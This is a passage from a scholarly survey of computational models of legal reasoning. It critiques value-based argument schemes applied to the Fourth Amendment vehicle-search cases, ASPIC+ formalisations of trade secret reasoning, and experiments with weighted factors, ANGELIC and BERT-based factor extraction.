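A further scheme, VAS6, derives a ranking of the values themselves. If the winner's value was promoted no more strongly than the loser's and still prevailed, it must be more important. Bench-Capon and colleagues add an axiom for extending preferences to other values, but as printed it places no limit on the degrees in its conclusion. They presumably need the principle that a preference between pairs survives if a higher-ranked value replaces the preferred one, or a lower-ranked value replaces the other, with the degrees unchanged. This assumes that one can compare degrees across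 values, so that strong promotion of privacy matches strong promotion of law enforcement.

### The arguments from Carroll and Sanders

Bench-Capon and colleagues apply VAS5′ to *Carney* with two precedents, *Carroll* for the majority and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arkansas v. Sanders* (1979) for the minority. In *Sanders*, police in Little Rock had a tip about a green suitcase and watched a man put it in the trunk of a taxi. They stopped the taxi, opened the unlocked suitcase without a warrant and found marijuana. The Court held that they had needed a warrant.

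The three cases have these factors:

| Case | Factors for the government | Factors for the person searched | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll | on highway (exigency, strong) | vehicle (privacy, weak) | government |
| Sanders | none | vehicle (privacy, weak), unlocked (privacy, weak) | person searched |
| Carney | parking lot (exigency, strong) | vehicle (privacy, weak) | to be decided |

The majority argues that a decision for California promotes {(exigency, strong)} and a decision for Carney promotes {(privacy, weak)}. *Carroll* involved the same two sets and the government won, so the first set ranks above the second and California should win.

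The minority adds a value that Bench-Capon and colleagues call observance, meaning that the police should get a warrant whenever they can. A decision for Carney then promotes {(privacy, weak), (observance, strong)}, and the minority claims that, under *Sanders*, this set ranks above {(exigency, strong)}.

The factors listed for *Sanders* do not yield that preference. They give {(privacy, weak)} on one side and the empty set on the other, so the case shows only that a little privacy is better than nothing. Bench-Capon and colleagues explain in prose that exigency was strong because the suitcase was in a car, and observance was strong because the police could have acted before it was put there. Adding two more factors would represent these reasons in the model.

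But the opinion in *Sanders* does not support those degrees. The U.S. Supreme Court assessed exigency as of immediately before the search, when the police already controlled the suitcase, and Arkansas had conceded that there was no special urgency. The Court also held that the suitcase was no less a place for private belongings because it was unlocked. On that reading, privacy was strong and exigency was absent, so the case cannot show that anything outranks strong exigency.

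The minority's argument has two further problems, both easier to repair. One is that Bench-Capon and colleagues attach observance to the parking lot factor, which already favours California. One of their axioms says that no factor can favour both sides, so under the formal rules observance would count for California. Attaching observance to a separate factor, that a warrant was easy to obtain, would avoid this.

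The other problem is that no scheme derives a preference between sets from a precedent. VAS3, adapted to degrees, compares only one pair with another. That is enough for the majority, whose sets have one member each, but not for the minority. Even if one accepts the paper's reading of *Sanders*, one could use VAS3 to infer from it that weak privacy outranks strong exigency, the reverse of *Carroll*. The minority would then need VAS4, also adapted to degrees, to object that observance was the better value on the winning side. The printed version of that scheme mistakenly puts the better value on the losing side. It would be simpler to add a scheme that ranks the winner's whole set above the loser's.

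In *California v. Acevedo* (1991), the Court allowed the police to search a bag in a car trunk without a warrant, although they had seen the suspect put it there. Bench-Capon and colleagues reconcile this decision with the earlier ones by adding clarity as a fourth value. They infer that {(clarity, strong), (exigency, weak)} ranks above {(privacy, weak), (observance, strong)}. However, Bench-Capon had already written that the Court, with several new members, explicitly departed from *Chadwick* and *Sanders* in *Acevedo*. A court that overrules a precedent does not have to be consistent with it, and if modellers can always add another value, they will rarely find an inconsistency.

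### Who decides the degrees?

The majority's argument depends on rating the exigency in the parking lot as strong. Bench-Capon and colleagues describe the lot as less exigent than the highway in *Carroll*, but they use only two degrees, strong and weak, and rate both places as strong. If exigency in the lot were weak, *Carroll* would not settle the case, because a preference for strong exigency over weak privacy does not extend to weak exigency.

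Bench-Capon and colleagues admit that judges may be disputing such ratings, which their model takes as given. In *Pierson*, for instance, one can ask how strongly a decision for Post promotes the social benefits of hunting, how strongly a decision for Pierson promotes legal certainty, and which degrees of one outweigh which degrees of the other. Their schemes deal only with the last question, as they believe most work in the field does. They also point out that the ratings express values, since someone who rates a small intrusion as a serious loss of privacy already treats privacy as important.

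The 2013 schemes leave out much of the disagreement in *Carney* because they start from conclusions about how much privacy could be expected and how urgent the search was. Stevens argued for his conclusions from the facts, citing the bunk beds to show that the expectation of privacy was high and the nearby courthouse to show that the search was not urgent. The 2010 rules let the parties argue step by step for conclusions of this kind.

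### Values as reasons to adopt a rule

Elsewhere, Prakken uses values to argue for adopting a rule, which then decides the case. In *Reconstructing Popov v. Hayashi in a framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, Prakken (2012) models a Californian dispute over a baseball hit into the stands. Popov had the ball in his glove when a crowd attacked him and he lost it. Hayashi, who had done nothing wrong, picked it up. Nobody could prove whether Popov would otherwise have kept it. The judge found that both men had a legitimate claim and ordered them to share the ball's value equally. In Prakken's reconstruction, a rule must be fair to be valid, so he does not need to rank values. A rule that gave the ball to either man would ignore the other's claim, which would make it unfair and therefore invalid.

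Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson had reconstructed the same case in 2007, using values to resolve conflicts between arguments, as in Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks. Their values included public order as well as fairness. Prakken considers his version closer to the judge's wording and finds little basis for public order in that wording. His version has the advantage of showing why the judge rejected both one-sided rules, but it avoids ranking values only because a single value was at stake.

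Prakken (2014), in *Formalising debates about law-making proposals as practical reasoning*, considers rules with competing benefits. He uses two schemes, one for arguing that an action is good because it has a set of good consequences, and one for arguing that it is bad because it has a set of bad ones. His first example is a Dutch bill on minimum sentences, with three good consequences and two bad ones. Evidence that heavy sentences do not reduce reoffending defeats one of the good consequences, which leaves two on each side and no clear winner by count. His second example is a 1974 New Hampshire case in which Olga Monge claimed that her employer had fired her because she refused to go out with her foreman. The old rule let employers dismiss workers like her for any reason, which protected their freedom to run their businesses. The court added an exception for bad faith, malice and retaliation,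 for the sake of the economic system and the public good, and Monge won. Here Prakken does need a preference between the two sets of consequences, and he takes it from his reading of the court's decision.

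## Trade secret cases: values as arguments or as numbers

In the hunting and search cases, each ranking of values rests on one or two precedents. US trade secret law offers more material, since CATO describes 148 cases by their factors. In *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for legal case-based reasoning in ASPIC+* (online 2013, in print 2015), Prakken, Wyner and colleagues turned CATO's way of arguing into argument schemes. The paper leaves values out, but the schemes for values follow its method.

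### Distinguishing a precedent in ASPIC+

In the example, a bartender named Tony Mason invented a cocktail called Lynchburg Lemonade and discussed it with a sales representative of the Jack Daniel's distillery. He claimed that he gave away the recipe because he had been promised a part for his band in the promotion. About a year later the distillery was preparing a national campaign for the drink, and Mason got nothing. A jury found for him but awarded him one dollar.

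Prakken and colleagues treat Mason's case as undecided and cite *Bryce* as the precedent. Bryce, a software company, had presented its method for designing information systems to a potential customer. The customer copied the method into a manual, and Bryce won the case.

| Factor | Favours | Mason | Bryce |
|---|---|---|---|
| plaintiff disclosed the secret in negotiations | defendant | yes | yes |
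| plaintiff took security measures | plaintiff | yes | yes |
| defendant knew the information was confidential | plaintiff | yes | yes |
| product was unique | plaintiff | yes | no |
| product could be reverse-engineered | defendant | yes | no |
| defendant agreed not to disclose | plaintiff | no | yes |
| products were identical | plaintiff | no | yes |

The main scheme reaches a decision:

- The new case and the precedent share the plaintiff factors P and the defendant factors D.
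- P outweighs D.
- Therefore, the court should decide for the plaintiff.

A preference scheme supports the second premise. If the plaintiff won a precedent that shares P and D with the new case, P outweighs D. Mason can argue that security measures and the distillery's knowledge outweigh his disclosure, because they did in Bryce's case.

This goes further than a fortiori reasoning, because Mason lacks two of Bryce's factors and faces one that Bryce did not. The distillery can use each difference as an undercutter. The possibility of reverse engineering undercuts the main scheme, because a preference that was enough for Bryce may not be enough against a defendant with an additional factor. Bryce's agreement and the identical products undercut the preference scheme, because the preference in Bryce may have depended on either one.

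A preference cannot defeat an undercutter, so Mason has to downplay the difference by undercutting the undercutter. CATO groups factors under more abstract ones, and a factor can offset another in the same group. It can cancel one that favours the other side, as Mason's unique product cancels the possibility of reverse engineering, or substitute for one that favours the same side, as his security measures substitute for the missing agreement. But Mason has nothing to offset the identical products, so that undercutter survives and his argument fails because the preference loses its support.

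Prakken and colleagues suggest two ways to rescue it. The products may have been identical in Mason's case too, but nobody thought it worth mentioning, or the factor may be too weak to distinguish the cases. Both are arguments about the factors themselves, which the formalisation takes as given.

Substitution, as Prakken and colleagues define it, is also too generous. Bryce had both taken security measures and obtained an agreement, while Mason had only taken security measures. Mason's case is still weaker on this point, but the scheme removes the difference entirely. Prakken and colleagues accept that the parties might have to argue about whether a substitute is strong enough, but leave the schemes for such arguments to later work.

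They also prove that the formalisation is consistent and closed under strict rules. Consistency means that arguments the framework accepts together never have contradictory conclusions, such as that Mason wins and that he does not. Closure means that these arguments also support whatever follows deductively from their conclusions. The proof relies mostly on general theorems about ASPIC+, so Prakken and colleagues only had to show that their axioms about cases and factors do not contradict one another. They did this by describing a miniature world with one factor, one precedent and one new case in which every axiom holds.

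The proof does not guarantee a decision, let alone a correct one. If two precedents with the same shared factors were decided for opposite sides, the schemes produce an argument for each party, and each argument can belong to its own consistent set. Choosing between them requires a preference from elsewhere.

### What values add, and what they lose

Values could supply that preference. Chorley and Bench-Capon (2005), in *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction*, had already linked each of CATO's 26 factors to one of five values:

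- **confidentiality agreements**, which make disputes easier to settle;
- **reasonable efforts** by owners to protect their secrets;
- **legitimate means** of developing a competing product;
- **questionable means**, such as bribery, which the law should discourage;
- **material worth**, since courts should not spend time on worthless secrets.

On this analysis, a decision for Mason promotes confidentiality agreements, reasonable efforts and legitimate means, while a decision for the distillery promotes only the last two. If an extra value strengthens a side, Mason wins, as he did before the jury. He does not need *Bryce*, so the differences between that case and his no longer matter.

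This approach loses detail. In *Sheets*, another case in the collection, a decision for the plaintiff promoted material worth, a decision for the defendant promoted reasonable efforts, and the defendant won. In *Mineral Deposits*, the plaintiff again had only material worth, while the defendant had both reasonable efforts and legitimate means, yet the plaintiff won. If an extra value always strengthens a side, no ranking of sets of values fits both decisions.

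The factors separate the two cases. The plaintiff in *Sheets* had taken no security measures and had disclosed the secret in a public forum, whereas the plaintiff in *Mineral Deposits* had disclosed its secret only in negotiations. But Chorley and Bench-Capon thought that the court in *Mineral Deposits* had relied on something that none of the factors captures. They quoted a commentary according to which the product had been lent in confidence.

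### How many precedents would be enough?

In their 2013 paper on values, Bench-Capon and colleagues defend this loss of detail with a counting argument. Five values form 2⁵ = 32 sets, which give 32² = 1,024 ordered pairs to compare, so about a thousand cases could in principle provide a precedent for every comparison. More than 25 factors form over 2²⁵ sets, or about 33.5 million, too many for any collection of cases to cover.

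The number of value sets has to be squared because either side can promote any value. Each factor always favours the same side, so one set of factors is enough to represent both sides.

A thousand comparisons is more than necessary, because that figure counts each pair of different sets twice and includes comparisons of a set with itself. If shared values also cancel out and an extra value always helps, the only comparisons left to decide are those in which each side has a value that the other lacks. There are (3⁵ − 2 × 2⁵ + 1) / 2 = 90 of them.

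Bench-Capon and colleagues add that the thousand comparisons become a million once values can be weak or strong. That figure is too high if each value is absent, weak or strong, which gives 3⁵ = 243 sets and 243² = 59,049 ordered comparisons. If weak and strong promotion of a value are instead separate items that can occur together, there are ten items, which form 1,024 sets and 1,048,576 comparisons. The formal definition allows this, since two factors can promote the same value to different degrees, but the weak promotion is redundant unless degrees are added together. Even the lower figure is about 58 times the original thousand, so the warning about degrees still holds.

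Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022), in *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning*, reduce the number of comparisons while keeping factors. They divide a trade secret case into five issues, including whether the plaintiff kept the information secret and whether the parties had a confidential relationship. They then apply the schemes from the ASPIC+ paper to one issue at a time and use legal rules to combine the answers.

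On the issue of a confidential relationship, three factors can favour the plaintiff and two can favour the defendant, so only (2³ − 1)(2² − 1) = 21 combinations have factors on both sides. The same calculation for all five issues gives 225 combinations. One precedent can settle several of these, and some factors, such as a waiver of confidentiality, are decisive by their nature. Bench-Capon and Atkinson conclude that a few leading cases per issue are enough.

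Dividing a case into issues achieves a similar reduction, which weakens the counting argument as a reason for using values. The two methods also overlap. Chorley and Bench-Capon observe that their five values are in effect the five issues of IBP, a program that Steffi Brüninghaus and Ashley built to predict outcomes. Values still have a separate role where no precedent covers an issue. The judges must then state their own preference, and Bench-Capon and Atkinson expect them to justify it by the values at stake.

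### Chorley and Bench-Capon's experiments

Chorley and Bench-Capon tested values on 32 trade secret cases, using 14 to build and refine their theories and 18 to test them. The theories were of the kind Bench-Capon and Sartor had described, and they built them in three ways. For a safe theory, they took from four precedents only what those precedents strictly supported. For a simple theory, they used as few factors as possible. For a value-driven theory, they began with a ranking of the five values and then looked for precedents to support it.

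They first let the highest-ranked applicable rule decide each case, with four methods of ordering the rules. Then they added all the remaining factors and ranked them only by the values they promote. If values explain why factors matter, this should help. The errors on the 18 test cases, including cases left undecided, were:

| Theory | Original factors only | All factors |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 3 to 8 | 4 to 6 |
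| simple | 4 to 5 | 6 to 7 |
| value-driven | 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 |

Chorley and Bench-Capon count this as evidence for values, but the support is mixed. The value-driven theory made two fewer errors with every method, but the simple theory always got worse, and the safe theory got worse with three of the four methods. Plaintiffs won 14 of the 18 test cases, so always predicting a win for the plaintiff would have produced only four errors.

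Weights worked better. In the value-driven theory, confidentiality agreements rank first, followed by legitimate means, then reasonable efforts, with material worth and questionable means last. Chorley and Bench-Capon gave the last two values a weight of 0.1 each. For each higher value, they doubled the weight below it and added 0.1, which gives 0.3 for reasonable efforts, 0.7 for legitimate means and 1.5 for confidentiality agreements. Each factor takes the weight of its value, and the side with the larger total wins. Mason's three factors add up to 0.3 + 0.7 + 1.5 = 2.5, against 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 for the distillery.

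With all the factors included, this theory misclassified two of the 32 cases. The safe theory misclassified one, an accuracy of 97%. Always predicting a win for the plaintiff would have misclassified 11. But the 32 cases include the 14 used to build the theories, so the 97% figure overstates how well the weights would work on new cases.

One of the errors was in *Scientology*, where the weights total 2.1 for the plaintiff and 1.7 for the defendant, although the defendant won. Chorley and Bench-Capon corrected it by borrowing IBP's classification of factors, multiplying the weights of decisive factors by ten and dividing those of weak factors by ten. *Scientology* includes a factor that IBP classifies as decisive, namely that competitors already knew the information.

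In a further version, they placed the factors for each value on a scale from strongly favouring the plaintiff to strongly favouring the defendant, and adjusted the factors' positions to find the best ones. The best results were again one error in 32.

If each value counts only once, the weights in the value-driven theory add no information to the ranking. Each weight is larger than the sum of all lower weights, so the highest-ranked value that only one side promotes always decides the case. The numbers matter when several factors for the same value add up, or when someone adjusts the weight of a single factor.

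### Can a court debate a weight?

Bench-Capon and colleagues object that Chorley's program presents a calculation without the reasoning that connects it to the precedents. Lawyers can read a judgment and dispute whether a factor was present, whether it serves a certain value, and how strongly. But the justification for a weight is that it came out of a learning process and performs well on test data, a justification Bench-Capon and colleagues call "very much scientific rather than legal".

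The objection applies only partly to the 2005 experiments. Chorley and Bench-Capon derived the weights from a ranking rather than by training a neural network, and a lawyer could challenge the claim that confidentiality agreements matter most. But no precedent supports making each weight double the one below plus 0.1, or making a decisive factor count ten times as much. Those choices affect the outcome when many small weights compete with a large one. Chorley and Bench-Capon were aware of the problem, and noted that methods which predict case law well often explain it badly.

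Rejecting numbers also has a drawback. A court often has to decide whether several minor considerations together outweigh a major one. The answer is a premise in VAS5, but adding up weights gives an answer for every case that anyone can check against past decisions.

Matthias Grabmair's program both predicts the outcomes of trade secret cases and argues for them, as Bench-Capon and colleagues describe in their survey *Computational Models of Legal Argument*. Grabmair and Ashley represented legal sources as sets of judgements that one factual situation is preferable to another because of its effects on values, and they used argument schemes to apply these value judgements to new cases. In 2011 they added intermediate legal concepts, so that two cases could be compared by how such a concept changes the effects on values. Grabmair implemented the formalism for his 2016 PhD thesis and tested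 it on CATO's trade secret cases. A lawyer who disagrees with a prediction can attack the argument for it, although that argument is only as good as the trade-off between values it relies on.

Programs can reach high accuracy without weighing values. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon developed ANGELIC, a method for turning case law into a hierarchy of factors with explicit conditions for accepting each one. In 2016 they applied it to cases about trade secrets, vehicle searches and wild animals, and their programs reproduced over 96% of the outcomes. Like the 97% in the 2005 experiments, this figure measures how well a model fits known decisions.

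Accuracy also does not show that a program decides for the right reasons. In 2021, Steging and colleagues trained machine learning systems on artificial cases, some generated from the rules of Dutch tort law, so that they knew the correct reasons in advance. Some systems reached high accuracy without learning the correct rules. That may be acceptable for forecasting outcomes, but a judge has to give the losing party a legally valid reason.

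### Identifying the factors

All these models, with or without weights, depend on someone having read the judgments and assigned the factors. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues, in *Argumentation Schemes for Reasoning about Factors with Dimensions*, make that step open to argument. Their scheme starts from facts placed on a scale:

- The new case has a certain fact.
- A precedent, a commentary, a definition or a party's own contention justifies treating a second fact as an instance of a factor.
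- The first fact points to the factor at least as strongly as the second.
- Therefore, the new case has the factor.

In *Pierson*, the scale runs from merely seeing the animal, through hot pursuit and wounding, to possession. Post's lawyer argued that hot pursuit was enough to count the fox as caught, which Pierson's lawyer denied. The decision became a precedent for Pierson's argument. The parties in a trade secret case could similarly argue about whether the plaintiff's security measures were strict enough to count.

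Researchers have also begun to automate the task of finding factors in judgments. Mumford and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to do this for the European Court of Human Rights, and passed the factors it found to a hand-built ANGELIC model of the right to a fair trial. With factors assigned by hand, that model's outcomes had matched the court's in 97% of forty cases. Bench-Capon and colleagues describe the first results of the automated version as encouraging.

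This division of labour avoids part of the objection to learned weights. BERT's weights are as opaque as any others, but its output is a claim that a case contains a particular factor. A lawyer can check that claim against the judgment and contest it without knowing how the program reached it.
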